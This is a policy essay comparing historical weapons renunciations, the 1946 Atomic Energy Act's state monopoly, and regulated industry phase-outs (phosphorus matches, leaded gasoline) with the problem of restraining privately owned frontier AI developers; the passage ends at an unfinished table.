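# Private development of frontier AI compared with state-owned weapons programs as an obstacle to national restraint

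## What governments owned when they gave up weapons, and who owns frontier AI

Several states have given up weapons of mass destruction, or programs that could have produced them. The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, South Africa took apart its six nuclear weapons in 1990 and 1991, and Sweden let its plans for a bomb lapse in the second half of the 1960s. A government can therefore turn away from a powerful technology even after decades of work on it, which makes these cases relevant to whether a government could slow the development of artificial intelligence. Those governments, however, owned most or all of what they gave up. Private companies build the most advanced AI, and these companies have investors to answer to and employees who can resign.

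Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training them. Renunciation is a state's decision to give up a weapon or weapons program that it has or could have. Restraint is a broader term for a state's decision to slow, pause or forgo a technology within its jurisdiction, whoever owns it. A country that stopped companies from training larger AI models would be practicing restraint but not renunciation, since the models are mostly commercial products.

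*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes the usual contrast between AI, which is developed mainly in the private sector with very little government oversight, and the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Telecommunications is a poor example, because a private company, AT&T, ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century under close regulation. The usual contrast therefore confuses who owns a technology with how far the state controls it, when a state can closely control a technology it does not own.

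### The American biological weapons program

By 1969 the United States had worked on biological weapons for about 25 years, and according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* the offensive program had only just come to fruition. Richard Nixon, in his first year as president, asked his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to look into the program. Kissinger talked to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard colleague who had persuaded more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). Kissinger then took his findings to the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior defense and foreign policy officials, whose members overwhelmingly agreed that the country did not need the weapons.

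Nixon announced the result on November 25, 1969: "I have decided that the United States of America will renounce" every biological weapon that kills or incapacitates. He could make this decision himself because he was commander in chief of the army that ran the program, and nobody outside the government had to agree.

In February 1970, Nixon extended his ban on biological weapons to toxins, which are poisons that living organisms make. The original ban did not make clear whether it covered bacterial poisons, which are not themselves alive. Because the government owned the weapons program, Nixon could settle the question with a second decision, less than three months after the first. If the ban had bound private companies, one of them would very likely have taken the question to court.

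Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile. Nixon ordered Fort Detrick, the Army's research center in Maryland, to become a center for cancer research. The Army's production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas passed to the Food and Drug Administration, which made it a center for research on toxic substances. Work on defenses against biological attack continued, according to Issues in Science and Technology, so the Nixon Foundation overstates the decision when it describes it as an end to all research. The defensive work probably made the order easier to carry out, because some of the people who knew how to handle dangerous organisms could keep doing so for the same employer.

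The government owned the laboratories, the production plant and the weapons stockpiles, and it paid the staff. Contractors could have sued over unpaid bills, but neither they nor their shareholders had a right to the program itself. Opposition had to come from inside the government. Officers and officials could argue against giving up the weapons until the president decided, and then they had to carry out the decision.

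The government may also have lost little by giving up the weapons. One stated reason for the decision was that they were unpredictable, and Kissinger's colleagues on the council thought them unnecessary. Renunciation is about as easy as it can be when the government owns the weapons and the president does not much want them.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's program left a fuller record, partly because Waldo Stumpf, who chaired its dismantling, wrote about it. Stumpf headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that enriched the uranium (enrichment raises the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction). According to Stumpf (1995), the work started as a study of nuclear explosives for mining and construction and officially became a weapons program in about 1977. President F.W. de Klerk gave the date as 1974. In 1979 the government gave Armscor, the state-owned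 arms manufacturer, the job of designing and building the bombs.

David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, who visited the sites and questioned many of the people involved, described how tightly the South African state controlled its weapons program. Armscor built the bombs in a plant called Circle, inside a vehicle-testing ground near Pretoria, marked only by a sign reading "Workshop" at the turn-off. Its staff weighed the enriched uranium to a tenth of a gram when it left the vault in the morning and again when it came back at night. The two halves of a bomb could leave the vault together only if three ministers and the head of government had each entered part of a code. Staff needed top secret clearance, which only native-born South Africans with no second citizenship could get.

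De Klerk took office in September 1989. That month he told his senior advisers that ending the country's isolation would mean dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear weapons program, according to Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. He set up a committee of senior officials from the Atomic Energy Corporation, Armscor and the armed forces. In other words, he asked the people who ran the program how to end it, and by November they had recommended dismantling and told him how to do it. He and his cabinet agreed. The enrichment plant closed on February 1, 1990, and de Klerk's written order followed on February 26. It covered six finished bombs and a seventh that was partly built, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* records. (Accounts that speak of seven weapons are counting the unfinished one.)

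Dismantling began that July. De Klerk chose to have the bombs taken apart one at a time, which preserved a deterrent until the last one. Destroying half of every bomb first would have disarmed the country sooner, but Wynand Mouton, the retired physicist he had appointed as independent auditor, thought the slower pace would also help the staff get used to the decision. Armscor staff melted the uranium down and sent it back to the Atomic Energy Corporation by night. Military guards patrolled the road at first, but Armscor withdrew them when they began to attract local attention.

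On July 10, 1991, South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The last uranium went back in early September. On March 24, 1993, more than three years after ordering the bombs' destruction, de Klerk told parliament that they had existed. By then, officials had shredded most of the classified documents.

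No court or shareholder could have objected to the decision, as much because it was secret as because the state owned the program. No private investor had money at stake, either. When the program ended, Armscor was just finishing a new complex called Advena. Advena and improvements to Circle had together cost 36 million rand, about $10 million at the 1994 exchange rate. A private owner would have wanted that money back, but the state absorbed the loss and turned both sites over to Denel, a state company, for commercial work. Stumpf put the cost of the whole program at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million, over ten years.

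The program also employed few people. Albright counted about 100 employees at Circle in the early 1980s and 300 at the end, roughly half of them in weapons work. Barletta and Ellington give about 400 at the peak and 1,000 over the program's life, perhaps because their figures include the scientists at the Atomic Energy Corporation. State employees can also resign, and some of those scientists had already begun to leave, discouraged after Armscor took over most of the work.

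Ownership explains how smoothly the order took effect, but not why de Klerk gave it. South Africa had built the bombs because it feared Soviet-backed forces in the region, above all the Cuban troops in Angola, who numbered about 50,000 at their peak. A December 1988 agreement provided for their withdrawal, and the Berlin Wall fell less than a year later. In Stumpf's view, the bombs had become superfluous and possibly a liability. De Klerk denied that he had wanted to keep them from a future black-led government, the Los Angeles Times reported at the time in *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. Outsiders have few ways to check either man's account, because Stumpf helped run the program and the state destroyed most of the papers. But the change in the country's security is on the public record, and it came before the order.

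De Klerk could instruct Armscor, but his order did not bind an engineer who had left Armscor and might sell what he knew. The state needed a statute for that, and in August 1993 South Africa made it a crime for any citizen to help develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or missiles to carry them. The United States had taken the same step for biological weapons in 1990, two decades after Nixon's decision, when Congress made private work on them a federal crime. Both countries needed legislation to extend their renunciations to people outside the government.

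### Sweden and its private shareholders

In Sweden the state and private industry shared the nuclear program, so the Swedish case gives some idea of how private ownership affects a state's renunciation of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden* (Jonter 2002) draws on the archives of AB Atomenergi, the company founded in 1947 to develop nuclear energy. The government owned four-sevenths of the company, and 24 companies, mainly in energy, mining, steel and engineering, owned the rest.

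Sweden never decided to build a nuclear bomb, but it kept the option open, and that option depended on the company AB Atomenergi. Under an agreement of December 1949, the state's defense research institute would study the design and effects of nuclear weapons, while the company worked on the industrial side. If parliament ever voted for a bomb, the company would supply the uranium, reactors and plutonium. The chosen technology suited both energy production and weapons. Heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, which Sweden could mine itself, and they also yield plutonium fit for weapons if the operators change the fuel often enough. Through the mid-1950s the company, whose engineers wanted to make heat and electricity, did what the institute asked and not much more.

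Then the price of imported uranium fell. *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (1999), from the Swedish nuclear inspectorate (SKI), describes how the United States at first tried to keep nuclear materials and know-how from Sweden. From 1953 it instead offered Sweden help with civilian nuclear power, and by the end of the decade it was selling uranium cheaply, on condition that Sweden accept inspections and promise peaceful use. In 1959 a Swedish government advisory body estimated that domestic uranium would cost 70 percent more than imports. Its members from private industry wanted to import uranium and accept the inspections, but the majority preferred to go on with a Swedish uranium plant for the sake of self-sufficiency.

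Industry's preference won out over the next few years. In 1965 a private consortium ordered the country's first commercial light-water reactor, a type that runs on enriched uranium, which Sweden would have to buy abroad. After that, a bomb would have required special reactors that served no other purpose, at the military's expense. The chiefs of staff complained that year that civilian planners were no longer considering a possible need for weapons, and they asked for preparatory design work and stocks of raw materials that would have cost about 50 million kronor. The defense research institute included such a plan in its budget request for 1966, but the government rejected it with parliament's backing, which in practice ended Sweden's pursuit of a bomb. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968.

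Swedish industry moved away from the heavy-water program because of the cost of fuel and reactors, not because it opposed nuclear weapons. In 1961 and 1962, ASEA, a private engineering firm, studied whether the planned reactor at Marviken could produce weapons-grade plutonium. It concluded that the design could yield 125 kilograms a year, and it recommended keeping the reactor core at full size with possible weapons use in mind. The firm seems to have been quite willing to serve civilian or military customers.

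It's hard to say how much private ownership contributed to the outcome. American prices influenced the government as well as the companies, and the bomb was fiercely contested in Swedish politics. Jonter was also writing for the nuclear inspectorate, which wanted to show the IAEA that the weapons work had stopped, and he concentrated more on technical preparations than on politics. Still, his account gives no sign that any private shareholder delayed the renunciation, and it contains a fair amount of evidence that private buyers helped it along. Sweden didn't need to order the companies to stop, because the government declined to pay for the next step and they had no wish to take it on their own. Most of the facilities closed over the following 25 years, and by 1969, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), Sweden's weapons experts had become disarmament experts.

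A Swedish utility could give up the weapons option and make more money, because the profit happened to lie in generating electricity from imported fuel. Frontier AI companies sell the same models that a government might want to restrain, so a company that stopped training stronger ones would expect to lose customers to one that continued. The Swedish case is therefore good evidence that private ownership need not obstruct renunciation, but weak evidence about what happens when the owners' income depends on the technology to be restrained.

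### Who builds frontier AI

The leading American developers in late 2026 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, all in private hands. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a publicly traded company. OpenAI and Anthropic grew with money from outside investors, including cloud companies that also supply computers for training. Microsoft is one such investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic. The Cairo Review's 2026 article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says these firms are so tied into cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer products that a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that no one could resolve quickly. The US government buys and tests their models. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to voluntarily give the government access to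 new models for 30 days before release. It rejected licensing, which would have forbidden release without approval. President Trump has also shown interest in public shareholdings in the leading firms. In China, private and partly private companies also do most of the work, though the state has many more ways to steer them.

### The argument from ownership

Put together, these facts suggest an argument that private ownership is a serious obstacle to restraint. It runs roughly as follows.

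1. A government that renounced a weapon owned the plant, the material and the designs, or at least controlled the body that did. The US government owns none of the leading AI developers.
2. Weapons work was secret by default, so the government could choose who would learn of its decision, and when. AI companies sell their models to the public. A plan to restrict them would probably leak or need public debate, and opponents could organize before it took effect.
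3. AI companies have investors who paid for a share of future profits and who can go to court if the state destroys those profits. Weapons programs had no such investors.
4. AI researchers can leave a company that the government has restricted and carry on elsewhere, possibly abroad.
5. A president can direct the government's own staff and property by an order. To direct anyone else's, he needs a legal power, meaning an authority in statute or constitution that lets him order, forbid or condition what a private party does.

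Hence restraint of frontier AI needs law, where renunciation needed only an order.

The conclusion follows from the premises about ownership and legal power alone. Secrecy, investors and mobile staff affect how much difficulty the law will face once it exists. If a critic showed that researchers rarely move abroad, for example, the conclusion would still hold.

Even if restraining private AI developers requires a law, it may not require a new one, because Congress has already given presidents many powers over private industry. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Read literally, the act could let a president steer computing power toward a government project until nobody else had enough for a large training run, which would come close to a ban without any change of ownership. She adds that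 whether this would work in practice is contested, especially without the support of Congress or the courts.

Because South Africa dismantled its bombs in secret, outsiders had trouble believing that it had declared everything. The African National Congress, then the main opposition movement, suggested that the government might have hidden some of the uranium. IAEA inspectors spent 21 months comparing plant records with declared output, and Stumpf complained that the pressure on his country could have derailed the process. A restriction on companies that sell to the public would meet resistance sooner, but other governments would know that it existed.

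A more basic doubt is that AI may be hard to restrain because of the technology itself, regardless of who owns it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has uses across the whole economy, while the most important use of nuclear fission is in weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, but AI has no equivalent ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, but they are smuggled and rival producers may catch up. Finally, a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, while better AI brings advantage by degrees, so there is no clear point at which to stop. If this is right, a government that bought every AI company would still have most of the problem. It could not keep track of copies of a model the way Armscor could weigh its uranium. However, the article is about stopping the spread of AI between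 countries. A government that only wants to halt large training runs on its own territory has an easier task, because it would need to monitor data centers within its borders but not control every chip in the world.

Two replies address the ownership argument more directly. The first is that states routinely command private companies. The Cairo Review lists controls short of ownership, from mandatory reporting to licenses for computing power, and concludes that the contest is now about authority over the release of models, with ownership secondary. It expects the American firms to stay private but operate increasingly like regulated strategic infrastructure. Beijing can likewise compel China's AI companies without buying them, and it seems to fear that a takeover would drive out the talent that makes them useful. This reply has force, but most of the controls in the article give the state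 access to AI or early knowledge of it. A company may well accept such a demand because it also brings contracts and goodwill, whereas an order to stop work takes away the business itself. Evidence that governments can get companies to produce or share things therefore only partly supports the claim that they can get them to stop.

The other reply is that state programs have defenders too. Sweden's military chiefs kept pressing for the nuclear option until the government refused them the money. In South Africa, President P.W. Botha limited the arsenal to seven bombs in 1985, but Armscor completed most of its weapons after 1987 and won approval for a larger plant. The Soviet Union owned its entire biological weapons program and kept expanding it after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Nine states have nuclear arsenals today, and government control of those arsenals has not led them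 to give the weapons up. Looking only at renunciations leaves out the cases where a state owned a weapon and kept it.

The same could happen with state-owned AI. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a scenario in which the US government runs a single project to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. She expects that the project's main aim would be to build AGI before rival countries do. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Her proposals include rules for emergency pauses and a board with legal authority to block the training of new models. She would have little need to propose these if state ownership ensured restraint. Ownership lets a government act quickly on a decision to hold back, but the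 government still has to make that decision.

The value of that short path depends on what governments have achieved without it and how they have behaved when they had it. The first case is the American nuclear program after 1946, in which Congress made the federal government the only lawful owner of the essential materials while private contractors continued to do much of the work.

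## The state nuclear monopoly under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946

When Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the government already owned nearly everything that the law barred others from owning. The Manhattan Project, the Army program that built the first atomic bombs, had spent about $2 billion of public money on plants, materials and research. The Act created a state monopoly in which only the government could own or produce the material for bombs, and put a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge. The Act is probably the closest American precedent for keeping a technology out of private hands, but some of its success came from the government's existing ownership rather than the law itself.

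### Government ownership before the Act

The Army owned its plants but hired companies to build and run them, an arrangement usually called government-owned, contractor-operated. DuPont ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, for a fee of one dollar above its costs, until General Electric took over in 1946. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The companies supplied managers and engineers but no capital, so they had no plants to lose when the law changed.

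Officials also wanted to own the inventions. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for the government, and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, set out to patent the whole field. Wellerstein described their aim as "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry" in a radio report carried by WVIA (2008). By January 1947, the project's patent staff had logged more than 5,600 inventions, according to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*. They filed about 2,100 patent applications in secret, under a First World War statute that let the Commissioner of Patents keep an application from the public. Scientists and company employees had to sign over their rights, as Secretary of War Henry Stimson explained in a statement quoted by Picker (2014).

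The program was partly meant to keep scientists and contractors from using their patents to influence policy. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped invent the nuclear reactor, tried to do that. Groves told him to sign over his rights or leave the project, and Szilard signed.

The government had more difficulty getting the patents on plutonium. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley had worked out most of the basic chemistry before it had a federal contract, so the government did not automatically own the patents. The inventors, the University of California and Vannevar Bush all wanted them. The dispute over this single group of chemists' work lasted about ten years and ended in 1955, when the Atomic Energy Commission paid each inventor $100,000. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks this was well below what the patents would have sold for commercially.

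### What a private person could no longer do

The Act made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. Fissionable material meant plutonium and enriched uranium, and the Commission could add other substances. Anyone who already owned some had a right to just compensation, the payment that the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property. After 60 days, a private person could not even possess the material without the Commission's permission. The Act also barred American companies from producing it abroad. A mining company could still dig and own uranium ore, but needed a license to sell or ship it.

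The ban on private plants had one exception, for research equipment too small to make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Commission could keep hiring contractors, who had to report on their work, accept frequent inspections and ask permission before subcontracting. At least once a year the president decided how much material the plants would make. Lyndon Johnson used this kind of control in January 1964, when he announced that the country would cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut four plutonium reactors. He needed neither a new law nor the consent of the private companies that ran the reactors.

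Commercial uses of atomic energy required a license, and the Commission could not issue one until Congress had received a report on the proposed use and had been in session for 90 days. Congress also prohibited licenses for any activity that produced fissionable material, even as a byproduct. Because a uranium-fueled reactor produces plutonium as it runs, an electric utility could not own a nuclear power station.

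The Act's information rules intruded most on private life. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission had decided that publication would do no harm. Other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret from the moment someone thought of it, whoever that person was and whoever had paid for the work. Lawyers came to call it "born secret." A physicist who designed a bomb at home, with no access to government papers, committed a crime by sharing the design with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign country. Contractors could not show restricted data to an employee until the FBI had investigated the employee's character, associations and loyalty.

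An inventor could no longer patent a device useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. Congress revoked existing patents on such devices and provided compensation. If a device had other uses, as a vacuum pump does, its owner kept the patent for those uses but could not enforce it against nuclear production or research. Patents on peaceful uses of atomic energy remained valid, but the Commission could make the owner license them to others for a reasonable royalty. Inventors also had to report any invention useful for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, normally within 60 days, unless they had applied for a patent on it.

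Illegally producing or possessing fissionable material carried up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The maximum rose to 20 years for someone who meant to help a foreign country, and a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death for someone who meant to injure the United States. The same maximum penalties applied to giving away restricted data with either intent. The Commission could also ask a court to stop someone about to break the law.

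### The dispute over patents and property

Congress fought hardest over patents. Newman and Miller described the dispute soon afterward in *Patents and Atomic Energy*. They were hardly neutral, since James Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee that drafted the Act, but they explained the problem clearly. A patent application must describe an invention well enough for a skilled reader to copy it, and the Patent Office then publishes the description, so Congress could not protect both patent rights and secrecy. Some opponents of the Senate's text vaguely favored permanently secret patents. Newman and Miller thought this absurd because nobody could sensibly go to court over a patent that nobody was allowed to read.

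At one stage the House of Representatives replaced the Senate's patent provisions with a version that had no protection for secrets, although it also voted for the death penalty for people who leaked restricted data. A former assistant patent commissioner told a House committee that the Senate's patent section came straight from the Soviet constitution. The Senate had adopted the section unanimously, and its version eventually prevailed.

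Newman and Miller argued that inventors had lost almost nothing. Only the government could lawfully use a machine for making plutonium, so a patent on one had a single possible customer. An older statute already let the government use any patented invention and leave a court to set the royalty. This argument is correct but incomplete, because the patent was nearly worthless only after Congress closed the market in the same Act. It would not have reassured a company that was already selling such machines to private buyers.

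Hardly any companies were in that position. A witness told the Senate committee that inventors had assigned all the principal inventions to the government. Newman and Miller were a little suspicious of this, since only a few people had seen the secret files, and they suggested waiting to see who claimed compensation. Some claims were peripheral, such as the one in *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, where the claimants had applied in 1948 for payment on a 1929 communications patent. Others came late, such as those the Dutch electrical company Philips filed in February 1954. The Commission's Patent Compensation Board dismissed them because more than six years had passed, and Philips contested the ruling before the D.C. Circuit in *N. V. Philips' Gloeilampenfabrieken v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1963). These cases do not show how much the government paid in total, but it plainly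 did not have to buy out a working industry.

The strongest opposition was to compulsory licensing for peaceful uses, and it came from people who wanted to protect the patent system as a whole. They temporarily persuaded the House to drop the secrecy provisions, even though almost no one owned an atomic business and had a reason to lobby alongside them. AI companies could argue for property rights in general and would also have their own businesses to defend, so their opposition would probably be harder to overcome.

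### The retreat from the monopoly

Congress began to dismantle the monopoly after eight years with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own and run reactors under a federal license, though the government still owned the fuel. Companies could also get access to restricted data, and the test for declassifying it became looser. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reports that the Commission could now release anything that posed no undue risk, whereas before it could release only what would not adversely affect national defense. *Incentives & Awards* records that Congress also dropped the rule that had suspended patent rights in nuclear research. The patent section that WIPO publishes today revokes rights only where an invention is used in atomic weapons.

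Government ownership of nuclear fuel ended on August 26, 1964, when President Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964). The government gave up its automatic title to the fuel, according to the text on CustomsMobile, and utilities could own enriched uranium instead of leasing it.

The government retreated from its monopoly for several reasons. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in August 1949, so American secrecy no longer protected a monopoly on the weapon. Companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, which the 1946 Act had made impossible, and the government wanted them to put up the money. In *Statement by the President on the First Privately Owned Facility*, Johnson praised a new plant for reprocessing reactor fuel because private capital had saved the government from paying for it. He called it sound policy to hand industry a service that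 it was willing and able to perform. Congress had partly expected this change in 1946, when it listed stronger competition among private firms as one of the law's aims and predicted that the law would need revision.

Private people still cannot own atomic bombs, and the rules on restricted data still apply to bomb designs. For civilian reactors, Congress replaced government ownership with licensing, so a company could own a reactor but needed federal approval to build or run it. Emily de La Bruyère (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, credits this framework with safely keeping the United States ahead in both commercial and military nuclear technology. She seems to give it too much credit on the commercial side, because American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s. But the framework is fair evidence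 that a government can keep close control of a dangerous technology after it lets private companies own it.

The monopoly also did not restrain the government. Congress told the Commission to promote research and to produce whatever the president ordered. While the monopoly lasted, the American arsenal grew from a handful of bombs to tens of thousands.

### The same provisions applied to AI

AI's closest equivalents to fissionable material are advanced chips and the weights of a trained model, which are the numbers the model learns. The government could take title to chips, since they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers. But companies have bought millions of them, and the government would have to pay for any it took, whereas in 1946 almost nobody outside the government had any plutonium to sell. Title to the weights would be less useful, because the government could not recall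 a leaked copy. Mark and Scher also warn that better algorithms may let people train capable models on less specialized hardware, outside large data centers.

The ban on private plants would be easier to apply to AI. Congress could forbid private training above a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Smaller training runs would stay legal, just as small research equipment did in 1946. Large data centers are hard to hide, and a frontier training run occupies one for weeks or months. But a data center also does ordinary work for many customers, whereas Hanford existed only to make plutonium, so an inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from the other work there.

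The government could also copy the contractor system by taking ownership of the models and paying the current developers to train and run them. DuPont could agree to such terms because it had a chemicals business to return to after the war. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business, so they would probably ask for a much higher price or fight the takeover.

Secrecy would be the hardest part to reproduce. In 1946 most of the important secrets were a few years old, and the people who knew them had worked under Army security. Many AI methods are in published papers, and staff at competing companies in several countries know others. Mark and Scher consider the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for classifying AI research, but they think Congress would have to pass a new law first. They expect courts to treat classification as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which the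 government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. They also think enforcement would be harder than for nuclear research because a person can share AI research and start using it from a home computer.

Some lawyers have asked whether the present Act already covers AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes how it might. An advanced model might work out restricted data from public information, even if nobody designed it to. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's weapons work, could therefore issue a rule that models failing certain safety tests are likely to produce such data. Their developers would then need a permit under the existing system for access to restricted data. The institute rates this as somewhat unlikely without new legislation. Developers could object that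 the permit rule, or the Act itself, violates freedom of speech, and the government might struggle to show in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would harm the United States or help a foreign state.

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, are more willing to apply the Act. They rely on a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used public sources and interviews, but the judge still blocked the article. The judge also seems to have inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information itself. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model that gives out bomb-building instructions may well break the law. If a company publishes a model's weights and anyone can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights might be born secret too. AI companies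 have publicly warned that their models could help people make such weapons, which could make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

The *Progressive* ruling is weak support because it was a preliminary order that does not bind other courts, and the government dropped the case in September 1979 after a newspaper printed similar material. Even on Zhang and Henderson's reading, the Act covers only nuclear information. A company that kept its weights private could filter the model's answers and continue training larger models, so applying the Act would do little to slow frontier AI.

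Revoking patents would probably achieve little, because AI companies can protect their methods by keeping them secret. The duty to report inventions would be more useful, since a government that wants to restrain AI needs to know what the companies have discovered. The government could not easily repeat the wartime transfer of rights. Groves could make Szilard sign the transfer because the Army ran the only bomb project in the country, whereas an AI researcher can choose among several private employers.

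Criminal penalties are the easiest part of the 1946 Act to copy, and a 2026 bill to ban superintelligence already includes penalties similar to those in nuclear law. They might work fairly well against large AI companies, which have known premises and executives who could be deterred by the threat of prison, but would be less effective against someone who had copied a model's weights and left the country.

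A state monopoly on AI would have been simpler to establish before the industry existed. Congress passed the 1946 Act less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and before anyone had sold electricity from a reactor. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, according to figures that Mark and Scher cite. As with Seaborg's plutonium chemistry, the government did not pay for most frontier AI work and has no automatic claim to it.

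Congress may still have time to reserve the next stage of AI for the government. In 1946 it claimed plutonium and materials that the Commission had yet to identify. It could now forbid private ownership of a class of models more capable than any that exist. Nobody would lose an existing model, but companies would object that they had built data centers to train the forbidden ones. Their objection would grow stronger with every data center they finished, so delay would make the law more expensive. Pressure to loosen the law would also come sooner than it did for the nuclear monopoly, because AI companies already have paying customers and the nuclear power industry had none in 1946.

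## Industries that phased out a technology under regulation

Governments have sometimes made companies abandon a technology that already had millions of customers. In the United States, regulation drove white phosphorus out of matches, lead out of gasoline, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) out of refrigerators and spray cans. Private companies ran all three businesses throughout. Regulators phased out lead and CFCs through bans that took effect in scheduled steps, while Congress taxed white phosphorus matches so heavily that no manufacturer could afford to pay.

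### White phosphorus matches

White phosphorus made cheap matches that would strike on any surface. Its fumes destroyed the jawbones of match workers, who called the disease "phossy jaw." In 1909 the economist John Andrews studied 15 of the 16 American match factories for the federal Bureau of Labor (1910). He found 82 cases among workers from just three of the factories, and some of these workers had lost an entire jaw.

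A harmless substitute, sesquisulphide of phosphorus, added less than 5 percent to the cost of making a match. One manufacturer had put thousands of boxes of the harmless matches on sale, but customers didn't know about the disease and saw no reason to pay more, so the company went back to white phosphorus. Andrews concluded that competition was too intense for any company to switch alone. The Diamond Match Company, which owned the American patent on the substitute, offered to license it to competitors if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Two other large manufacturers said they would gladly obey a uniform law.

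The industry had not always been so cooperative. Some manufacturers had claimed that the disease had not been serious for twenty years. In *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*, Moss (1994) cites a letter in which one of the reformers recalled that Diamond began to help only after reformers had documented cases among its workers that the company had previously denied.

Moss also explains why the reformers chose a tax. No state wanted to ban the matches first, for fear of losing its factories, and the federal government at the time could not regulate business within a state, but it could tax. The House of Representatives approved the bill by 162 votes to 31, according to the congressional vote database Voteview, and *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) became law on April 9, 1912. The tax was two cents per hundred matches. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches cost about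 five cents, so the tax was two to four times the price of the box.

Congress gave the industry time to adjust. Imports became illegal on January 1, 1913, and exports had to stop a year later. The tax on manufacture began in July 1913, but manufacturers had until January 1, 1915, to sell their remaining stock without paying it. After that, a manufacturer who tried to cheat could lose his factory and go to prison for up to three years. *Regulations Concerning White Phosphorus Matches Under Internal-Revenue Law* (United States Internal Revenue, 1913) required every match company to list its ingredients under oath and submit samples. The Public Health Service also bought matches on the open market and tested them.

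The tax would have made every other manufacturer dependent on Diamond's patent. A representative of the independent companies told Congress that they had accepted licenses "through fear of impending legislation." Early in 1911 Diamond gave up the patent at President Taft's request, and anyone could then make the safe match. Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, called Diamond generous. Diamond probably also saw that Congress would hesitate to pass a law that gave one company a monopoly.

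White phosphorus matches soon disappeared from the American market. But the law covered only matches, and in 1925 federal investigators found phossy jaw among workers who made fireworks with white phosphorus.

France allows a comparison with state ownership because its government held a monopoly on making matches. The government had to pay for the poisoned workers, which seems to be why it quickly adopted the substitute and prohibited white phosphorus in 1897. A law that made private manufacturers pay for their injured workers might have had a similar effect. Finland and Denmark, however, had simply banned white phosphorus more than twenty years before France did.

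### Leaded gasoline

Refineries added lead to gasoline to raise its octane rating cheaply, which lets engines run more efficiently. In November 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency, the federal pollution regulator, limited the average lead content of each refinery's gasoline. The limit was to start at 1.7 grams per gallon in July 1975 and fall each July, to 1.2, 0.9 and finally 0.6 grams in 1978 (EPA, 1973).

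Ethyl Corporation, DuPont, two other chemical companies and a refiners' trade association sued to overturn the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on lead in gasoline. In January 1975 three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rules because the agency had not proved that lead from cars was itself a significant health hazard to a large part of the population, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). The full court set that ruling aside two months later and reheard the case. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), it upheld the rules, holding that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of actual harm. The court noted that about 90 percent of American gasoline still contained lead. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 1976, two and a half years after the agency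 had issued the rules.

The 1973 schedule shows how a phase-out spreads losses over time. Suppose a chemical company supplied all the lead for a billion gallons of gasoline a year. Gasoline contained 2 to 3 grams of lead per gallon in 1973, so at 2.5 grams the company would sell 2,500 metric tons a year. The table compares the sales it would lose under the schedule with those it would lose if the final limit applied from July 1974.

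| Year from July 1 | Limit (grams per gallon) | Tons sold under the schedule | Tons lost under the schedule | Tons lost with an immediate cut to 0.6 grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
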